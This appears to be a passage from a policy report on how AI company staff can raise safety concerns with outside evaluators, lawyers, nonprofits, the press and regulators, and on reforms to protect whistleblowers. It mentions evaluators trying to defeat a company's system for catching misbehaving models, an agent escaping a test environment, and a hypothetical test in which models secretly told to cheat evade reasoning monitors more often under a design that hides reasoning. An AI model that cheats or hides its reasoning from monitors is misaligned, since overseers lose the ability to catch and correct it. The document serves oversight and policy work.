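Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*.

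Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Much of what worried the three researchers OpenAI fired concerned architecture. An Anthropic engineer who thinks a new design will hide a model's reasoning could probably tell METR that she is worried about monitorability, but she couldn't describe the design. METR would then have to look for the problem in the model's behaviour.

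Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these without revealing what Anthropic removed. In METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. An employee who gives METR an important fact may therefore influence its conclusions without the fact becoming public.

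It is less clear whether staff can speak to METR in private. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators would be able to "speak directly to employees". METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, but Reuters does not report whether Anthropic agreed. METR's team also uses Anthropic's laptops and internal tools, so the company could in principle search any message an employee sends them there.

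The same freedom may not apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI began with a pilot in October. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's internal system for catching misbehaving models, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI redacted some of METR's findings from the pilot.

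On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that.

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms. The OpenAI columns draw on Transluce's announcement and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Further details come from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticises largely match those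 the evaluators published.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Which employees may talk | Staff generally, except on excluded topics | Staff whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
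| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| What the evaluator may publish | Its findings, with narrow redactions | Its findings, with redactions of confidential information | Its findings on released models only, with redactions of non-public information |
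| Whether it may explain those limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Omar, an engineer at OpenAI, wants to tell Apollo that his team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI hasn't approved him in advance, Apollo must involve the company before they can discuss it properly. If OpenAI has approved him, Omar can describe what happened, but Apollo can't publish his account unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

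That right puts some pressure on OpenAI to answer. But the company would also learn from a request for confirmation that somebody has talked, and it could probably guess who if only a few approved employees knew about the test. Omar should use this route only if he is willing to be identified by OpenAI.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved, and that it expects to work more closely with assessors over time. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says interviews with staff help outsiders find their blind spots, and objects that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Employees who see the company break one will therefore need to report it to someone else, such as California's attorney general.

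One clear advantage of Transluce's terms for staff is that their information could reach directors even if the public never sees it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to that committee.

### The auditor commitment in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four measures is a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters notes that the Accord does not specify how these reviews should work. Because the Accord is voluntary, it gives employees no enforceable right to speak to an auditor.

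OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi finds this plausible but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's separate promise of employee-like access. Both judgments seem right, since almost any serious outside review could satisfy the Accord's loosely worded pledge.

### Who should decide what staff can say

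For now, AI companies decide what their staff may tell outside evaluators, and they also choose the evaluators. Their main worry is that evaluators will take valuable information to a rival. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies had discussed having their own employees observe embedded evaluation teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic also says that malicious actors could misuse some of the information.

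Hackers are a danger too. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident.

These are good reasons to keep model designs and weights from evaluators, but much weaker reasons to control which employees can tell an evaluator whether a safety test took place. The answer would rarely help a competitor. It would also be very hard for anyone to speak to evaluators in confidence if a company employee were observing them.

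Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. He and his two colleagues maintain that they never engaged with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs", according to Koch. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that nobody could explain why they had to after Altman's promise.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluations. The letter asks for protection from retaliation, but Reuters does not specify whether this would cover employees who talk to evaluators or only the evaluators. Until a company publishes clear rules, an employee can reduce the risk by getting written permission that names the evaluator, the subject and the app.

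### Why a lawyer is usually the safest first contact

A lawyer who handles whistleblower cases can offer employees legal protections that an evaluator can't. The lawyer must keep a client's information confidential, and privilege normally protects their conversations. Both protections usually apply to a first consultation even if the employee never hires the lawyer, as long as they talk in private and on devices the employer doesn't monitor. Federal trade-secret immunity also covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer about suspected lawbreaking.

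Talking to a lawyer first also helps an employee avoid losing legal protection or a reward by reporting in the wrong order. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but someone who files anonymously must do so through a lawyer to qualify for a reward.

Attorney-client privilege covers what an employee and their lawyer tell each other, but a court can still make the employee testify about what they saw at work. In-house lawyers represent the company, so the company can decide what to do with anything an employee tells them. Trade-secret immunity may not cover disclosing a danger the employee knows is lawful, so it is sensible for the employee to describe the problem to their own lawyer in general terms first and let the lawyer decide whether they need technical details.

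Cost can keep employees from hiring a lawyer. Many employment lawyers charge by the hour, though some work for a share of what the client wins. Working for a share suits securities fraud cases, because the SEC pays successful whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If the SEC collected $10 million, the whistleblower would receive $1 million to $3 million, and a lawyer on a one-third share would earn about $330,000 to $1 million. A report that a lawful model is dangerous earns no reward, so a lawyer working for a share would be paid only if the employee later won a retaliation case.

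### Support organisations

Nonprofits partly fill this gap. The five in the table rely mainly on grants and donations and generally don't charge the people they help.

| Organisation | What it offers | What confidentiality it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) | Guidance for AI insiders, including a way to ask independent experts whether a concern is serious | Insiders can stay anonymous and ask questions without revealing secrets, but it is not a law firm |
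| Psst | An encrypted online "safe" for information, which can connect people who have similar concerns, and legal help | Encryption protects the material. Privilege depends on whether a lawyer is advising the person |
| The Signals Network | Legal, psychological, security and media support, often for people who have spoken to the press | Its staff can promise discretion, but only the lawyers it arranges can offer privilege |
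| Whistleblower Aid | Lawyers who help people make lawful disclosures | Lawyer-client privilege |
| Government Accountability Project | Legal representation and public advocacy | Lawyer-client privilege for people its lawyers advise |

An employee who is unsure whether their worry is reasonable might start with AIWI, because its experts can judge a general question about a safety test without learning which company ran it. Someone who already has documents or expects to lose their job needs a lawyer. These organisations can't take every case, so waiting until the week of a dismissal to contact one is risky.

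A court may order someone who isn't a lawyer to hand over messages, even if that person promised discretion. Before describing the problem, an employee should ask whether a lawyer is handling the conversation and who else can read it.

Some of these groups also campaign. Karl Koch of AIWI and Amber Scorah, a co-founder of Psst, co-wrote the opinion piece that criticised OpenAI over the October dismissals. The groups' interests usually match those of the people they help, but a campaigner may value publicity more than an employee who wants to keep their job does. A lawyer representing that employee has to put the employee's interests first.

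### Why the press offers the least protection

American whistleblower statutes usually list who may receive a protected report, and journalists are rarely on the list. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't stop a private employer from punishing someone who talks to the press, because it restrains only the government. The few protections that can apply include Connecticut's free-speech statute and the federal right to discuss working conditions.

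In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Two Boeing auditors thought the company had weak controls over the computer systems behind its financial reports. They complained internally and then spoke to a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer. Boeing fired them for giving information to the media without permission. The act lists Congress and regulators as recipients of protected disclosures, and the auditors argued that a newspaper story could bring the problem to the attention of either. The court, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, rejected this argument.

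Journalists can promise anonymity, and California law generally prevents a court from holding them in contempt for refusing to name a source. But these protections don't stop the company from identifying the source through its own access logs and firing them.

Insiders still go to the press when they think nobody else will act. The United States has no general AI regulator, and companies do not always disclose incidents promptly. Koch et al. write that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about at least one incident involving its agents, until outside investigators found it. A news story can also warn customers and other companies directly, which a confidential report to an agency may never do.

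### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. He told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him. He left days later with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, according to Hindustan Times.

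A public resignation avoids some of the risks of leaking. Coxon could point to a published report and describe what researchers believed without revealing a secret. A company also can't fire someone who has already left. But people who resign usually give up their unvested shares and their access to evidence. They will also find it harder to sue for retaliation, because they would have to show that the company effectively forced them out.

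After Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed "pacing" advanced AI research. He may have influenced them, but METR's report and the July letter from more than a thousand AI company employees may have too. His approach suits a general warning much better than a specific one. Someone who knows about an unpublished failed test would still have to keep the result confidential after resigning, and would need to take it to a lawyer or a regulator.

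## What could companies and governments offer that would work better?

The best-supported reform is to reduce what people lose by speaking up, because employees report more problems when losing their job would harm them less. The cheapest reform is probably for each company to approve an app that staff can use to talk to evaluators and directors. No AI company seems to have tested either, so the evidence comes from fraud, workplace safety, aviation and intelligence work.

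### What whistleblowers lose

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

In 37% of the 27 employee cases examined closely, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who were named, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly. That is about 14 of 17 people, a small sample.

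*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) traced up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act and compared each one with a colleague of the same sex and similar age in a similar job. Even ten years later, the whistleblowers' incomes were about 7% to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. But the study used income data for each person's neighbourhood, so it could miss a pay cut if the person didn't move. More than a third of the whistleblowers said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation.

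An AI researcher could lose far more than that in unvested shares, but they might find another job quickly, unless other AI companies were wary of hiring them.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that at least 43% of the whistleblowers they studied had feared retaliation and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. These were mostly famous people who had spoken up anyway, so both concerns may be more common among those who stay silent.

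### An approved channel to evaluators and the board

A company could give its staff an encrypted messaging app for raising safety concerns with its outside evaluators and one or two independent directors. Employees would no longer risk dismissal for using an unapproved app, and they would have a dated record of what they reported. Korbak may no longer have such a record of his Signal chats with METR's contractor.

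The company needs records too, so the app would store an encrypted copy of every message for a fixed period, such as three years, and then delete it unless the company had a legal duty to preserve it. The app would split the decryption key between the company and an outside law firm, so that neither could read the copies alone. The policy would list the only reasons for combining the two halves, such as a court order or a leak investigation with evidence against a particular person.

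The technology is fairly ordinary. Many banks bought software to archive text messages after regulators fined them for failing to keep records. But a bank can usually read its own archive, so the banks' experience doesn't show whether people would speak frankly in a channel with a split key.

The app could also reveal who was talking to evaluators, even if nobody read the messages. The company could make such contact less revealing by enrolling all its technical staff and asking evaluators to contact many of them routinely. Employees would still have to trust the law firm, which the company would be paying.

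### Written rules on Signal and personal phones

Staff also need to know which conversations belong in the approved app. The rules could fit in a short table:

| Conversation | Where it may take place | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Secret details of a model | Company systems only | The usual work records |
| A safety concern for an evaluator or director | The approved app | An encrypted copy for three years |
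| Arranging a meeting with an outside researcher | Any app | Nothing |
| Pay, working conditions or whether to sign an open letter | Any app, on a personal device | Nothing |
| Advice from the employee's own lawyer | A personal device | Nothing |

Clear wording matters because people often obey rules that don't bind them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office finding that this happens with broad non-disclosure agreements. A vague ban on "unapproved channels" could similarly stop someone from having a conversation that is allowed.

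A sensible policy on Signal would apply to everyone and give a warning for a first breach that revealed no secret. The rules would be worthless if executives used Signal for work while the company dismissed researchers for doing so. Banning Signal altogether would be simple, but it could unlawfully restrict staff from discussing their working conditions, and people would probably ignore it.

### Phone inspections with limits

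When a company has good reason to suspect a leak, an outside forensic examiner, rather than the company's security team, could search the employee's phone. The company would first put its request in writing, naming the suspected recipient, the dates and the information it was looking for. The examiner would copy the phone immediately, so that nothing else could disappear, and seal the copy while the employee called a lawyer. The company would receive only the messages that matched its request.

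Courts have used similar procedures. In *Playboy Enterprises v. Welles* (1999), a federal judge in California let a neutral expert copy the hard drive of a defendant who had deleted emails. Her lawyer saw the recovered emails first and had to hand over only those that were relevant and not privileged.

This would make employees less afraid that a search for one chat would expose their whole private life. It would also help when investigators are careless rather than malicious. Balesni wrote on X that part of him hoped his dismissal was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

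But a copy of a phone contains much more than one chat, and California law might not let an employer demand one, so employees should be able to give the examiner only the relevant chat. The examiner might also favour the company paying them, so staff should help choose the examiner before any dispute begins. If the messages have already disappeared, nobody can reconstruct the conversation fairly from the chat.

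### Written reasons and outside review

A company could promise to give everyone it dismisses a letter stating which rule they broke, what they did and what the evidence is. If the person had raised a safety concern in the past year, a retired judge or an arbitrator would review the case before the dismissal took effect. The reviewer would sign a secrecy agreement, read the full file and check how the company had treated other people who did the same thing.

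A letter giving the reasons for their dismissal would by itself have answered the main complaint of the three researchers OpenAI fired, who say they still don't know what information they supposedly mishandled. British employees who have worked for long enough can already demand written reasons, and the employer has 14 days to reply. American intelligence staff who allege retaliation can ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside government agencies. That panel can only recommend a remedy, so a company that wanted its staff to trust a similar review would have to agree in advance to accept the result.

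The company could suspend the employee's access during the review, so a real leaker could do no further damage. Paying someone with a $300,000 salary during a three-week review would cost about $17,000. Some employees might raise a trivial concern just to get a review, but the company could afford reviews at that price.

Company lawyers may object more strongly to the letter, because it would commit the company to one explanation that the employee could later challenge in court. That risk is real, but it is much smaller for an honest employer with good evidence.

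### Protecting equity during a dispute

Employees would be less afraid for their savings if companies promised to leave vested shares alone and let critics join share sales on the same terms as everyone else. A company could also have a third party hold unvested shares in escrow until a dispute ends, instead of cancelling them.

Priya, the hypothetical employee with $3 million in vested shares, was due to receive another $1 million over two years. If her dispute lasted 14 months, about $583,000 of that would go into escrow, and she would receive it if she won. If she lost, the company would get the money back, so the escrow would cost it nothing and an employee who expects to be fired would have little reason to make up a complaint.

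Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation. They warn that without it, a court might decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to value. A law would also be safer than a promise that the company could withdraw, though neither would help Priya pay her rent during those 14 months.

### Interim pay and legal costs

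Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when US unemployment benefits rose sharply, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. The increase was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This is good evidence that fear of losing income had kept people quiet about real problems.

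A seminar abstract of the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law fully protecting whistleblowers from job loss would increase complaints by 36.9%. No law protects people fully, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

The lesson applies to AI companies, but the amounts don't. California pays at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits, while a $300,000 salary is almost $5,800 a week. Some researchers also have enough savings to manage without help. Contractors and junior staff usually have less, and workers on visas may have to leave the country if they can't find another job.

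Britain has a more useful model, called interim relief. A whistleblower can apply to a tribunal within seven days of being dismissed. If the tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to keep paying the salary until the case ends, and the employee doesn't have to repay it if the claim fails. But seven days is a short deadline, and many applicants can't show that early that they will probably win.

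A retaliation fund could help more people. NELP (2022), an American workers' rights group, discusses such funds for California. Its survey of 1,000 people there found high rates of retaliation and low rates of reporting. A fund for AI employees might pay 60% of salary for six months and up to $100,000 in legal fees. Someone earning $300,000 could receive up to $190,000, so supporting 20 such people a year would cost up to $3.8 million. A small levy on frontier developers could cover this.

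The fund would sometimes support people who turned out to have leaked secrets or broken other rules. Taxpayers might also resent paying people who own millions of dollars in shares. Loans that the employee repays after selling shares or winning the case would reduce both problems.

### Rewards

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so their staff can sue under the False Claims Act and receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The three settled reward cases in the study paid an average of $46.7 million. Weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, so the rewards don't seem to have produced many false accusations.

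Industries differ in other ways too, so Dey and colleagues ran a better test, using three appeal-court rulings that made False Claims Act lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the United States but not in others. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more of these lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating them, and more of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the extra cases had merit. The share of whistleblowers who had first complained inside the company did not fall.

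Rewards may also deter misconduct. Chicago Booth describes a study by Lee in which companies exposed to state false-claims laws were 7% less likely to commit accounting fraud.

These results support rewards for AI employees who report lawbreaking, such as a company lying about a failed safety test. But the usual reward is a share of a fine, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing. Even when a company breaches SB 53, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, so a reward of 10% to 30% would be at most $100,000 to $300,000. That is far less than the unvested shares Priya could lose are worth.

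Beri and Baker recommend raising either the fines or the whistleblower's share of them. They would keep the reward smaller than the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, pay the fine and split the profit.

When a danger breaks no law, a government could still pay a fixed award if a report led the company to fix a serious problem. Nobody has tested this. An award could tempt someone to exaggerate a danger, or to delay reporting it until it was serious enough to qualify. Protecting whistleblowers' income seems a better first step, particularly since at least 87% of the people Beri and Baker studied appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons.

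### Protection for dangers that break no law

*Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) describes two workers, in Georgia and Ohio, whose employers fired them after they told their superiors about health and safety problems. Both lost in court because what they had reported was legal. The Georgia worker had reported understaffing at a healthcare provider.

Waiting for the law to catch up with AI may take too long. Bullock and Arnold point out that the music-sharing service Napster launched in 1999 and that US courts were still deciding in 2005 whether similar services were legal. There is precedent for protecting workers who report dangers that break no law, since railway workers already have this protection when they report hazardous conditions.

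Legal protection from retaliation can save lives if employers take it seriously. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied states whose courts stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and these protections accounted for 14% of the national decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), they also reported that statutes against retaliation improved safety only when the penalties were strong enough.

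That might explain why Dyck and colleagues found no benefit from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections. After the act passed, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. But the share that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%, which would have reduced the employees' share even if just as many employees had spoken up. The finding is therefore weak evidence against legal protection in general.

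For AI companies, this suggests adding a serious fine for retaliation, which SB 53 lacks. The benefits might not be as large, because workplace injuries are common and easy to recognise, while experts disagree about which AI models are dangerous.

Sayidali and colleagues would extend protection to unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off when they find something embarrassing. AIWI wants public warnings to be protected when other reports have failed, when other reporting would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

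### A government office that can understand the report

Employees with full legal protection may still stay silent if nobody in government can understand a report about model architecture. Beri and Baker propose a specialised AI whistleblower office that would accept and investigate anonymous reports. It could also advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds for concern.

The office would need enough staff to handle its tips. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips, while its whistleblower team reportedly had only 30 to 50 employees, or one for every 500 to 830 tips. Frontier developers employ far fewer people than the companies the SEC oversees, so an AI office might need only about a dozen specialists. But it would have to recruit them from a small field in which companies pay much more than the government, and many would have friends at the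 company they were investigating or own shares in it.

Employees must also hear about the office. Heese and Leonelli note in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (2025) that people often don't know that a regulator accepts tips, or doubt that it will investigate them. Regulators increasingly publicise cases in which a whistleblower helped. If an AI office did the same, it would have to leave out anything that could identify the whistleblower.

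Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization already risk losing their jobs and going to prison. The office could make theft less tempting and less likely by leaving sensitive documents at the company and sending cleared officials to read them there.

### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain several weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to TWA.

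The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then began collecting reports of near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no such power, took over the collection in 1976.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Experienced analysts read it and may call the sender with questions. They remove names and other identifying details, return the identifying part of the form to the sender, and add the report to a public database. If several reports reveal a hazard, NASA sends an alert.

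The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, unless they involve accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how many lives the system has saved.

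AI companies could use a similar system for near misses, such as an agent escaping a test environment. A neutral body could warn other companies about a weakness without naming the one that found it. But aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters and AI has only a few frontier developers, so the source might be identifiable even with the name removed. NASA's system also protects pilots from the regulator, while AI employees mainly fear their employer. A public database would also be unsuitable for secret model designs.

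### What intelligence agencies do with secrets

Intelligence agencies have to handle complaints that nobody can safely publish. Under a 1998 law, an American intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The inspector general then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress. Everyone who reads it must have permission to see classified information.

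The system failed in 2019, after an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence missed the seven-day deadline for sending it to Congress after government lawyers advised him that he did not have to send it. Congress received it weeks later, after Atkinson told its intelligence committees that the complaint existed. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

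Just Security describes a Senate Intelligence Committee proposal that would fix part of this problem. A whistleblower could ask the agency for instructions on contacting Congress securely, and could go to Congress directly if the agency sent none, so the agency couldn't block a complaint by doing nothing.

AI companies could copy the deadlines and the secure reading rooms. They could also appoint an internal inspector whom only the independent directors could remove, and require the inspector to send any unresolved complaint to the government after, say, 21 days. But a company inspector would have only the powers the board allowed, without a government inspector general's legal powers to demand documents. The events of 2019 and 2020 also show that a formal guarantee helps little if the person under scrutiny can remove the inspector.

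### Would this help spies and competitors?

A company's strongest objection to new reporting channels is that each one gives more people access to its secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their secrets, but argues that the pending federal bill safeguards that interest. The bill would not protect someone who gave secrets to a rival.

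Other precautions can limit the danger. A first report rarely needs technical details, and an official can read the documents later at the company without copying them. Recipients should disclose any shares they own in AI companies, and wait a year or two before working for a competitor of a company whose secrets they have seen.

A spy would gain little from such a channel, because they would have no obvious reason to send stolen secrets to a government official or an independent director. If the spy made a genuine safety report as cover, the company could still fire them for a theft it could prove.

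The remaining risk is that someone hacks or bribes the recipients. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. An office that stored the designs of every frontier model would be an even more attractive target. Telling five vetted officials about a design that 200 employees already know adds little risk, as long as the documents stay where they are.

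### A concern about a secret design

In this hypothetical example, Ines is a researcher at a frontier developer that has adopted all of these reforms, and Congress has protected reports of dangers that break no law. She learns that the company's next model will do much of its reasoning without writing it down. This is legal, but she thinks it will make dangerous behaviour harder to catch.

On 1 March she uses the approved app to write to an independent director and an outside evaluator. She says the new design could hide reasoning from human monitors, but doesn't explain how the design works. The app gives her a dated receipt. The evaluator isn't allowed to see the design, so the director sends a technical adviser to read the documents at the company.

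The evaluator tests the model's behaviour instead. It gives the old and new models 200 tasks each, with a secret instruction to cheat, and asks monitors to catch the cheating by reading the models' written reasoning. The monitors catch the old model 180 times and the new one 110 times. This drop in the detection rate, from 90% to 55%, turns Ines's general worry into a specific result.

On 20 March the company decides to release the model anyway, with extra software to monitor it. Ines doesn't think this is enough and contacts the government office. Two officials read the documents at the company and share her concern. They can't forbid the release, but they ask the board to explain in writing why it thinks the software is enough.

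Five days later a news site describes the secret design. The company opens a leak investigation, and Ines is one of 200 people who knew about the design. Investigators also learn that she has a Signal chat with someone who knows the reporter. They ask an outside examiner to search that chat for messages about the design sent between 1 and 25 March. The chat has a disappearing-message timer, and the examiner finds nothing relevant. The archived messages in the approved app show that she never described the design to the evaluator.

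A security manager still wants to dismiss her because she used a disappearing-message timer. The company has to put that reason in a letter, and the outside reviewer finds that the company's rules allowed her to use Signal for private conversations, so she keeps her job and her shares. If the examiner had found that she sent the design to her contact, the company could have dismissed her despite her earlier report.

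The board eventually delays the release by a month, and the extra software raises the detection rate to 75%. Ines still thinks that is too low, but the directors disagree and release the model along with the evaluator's results. The company never finds out who spoke to the news site.
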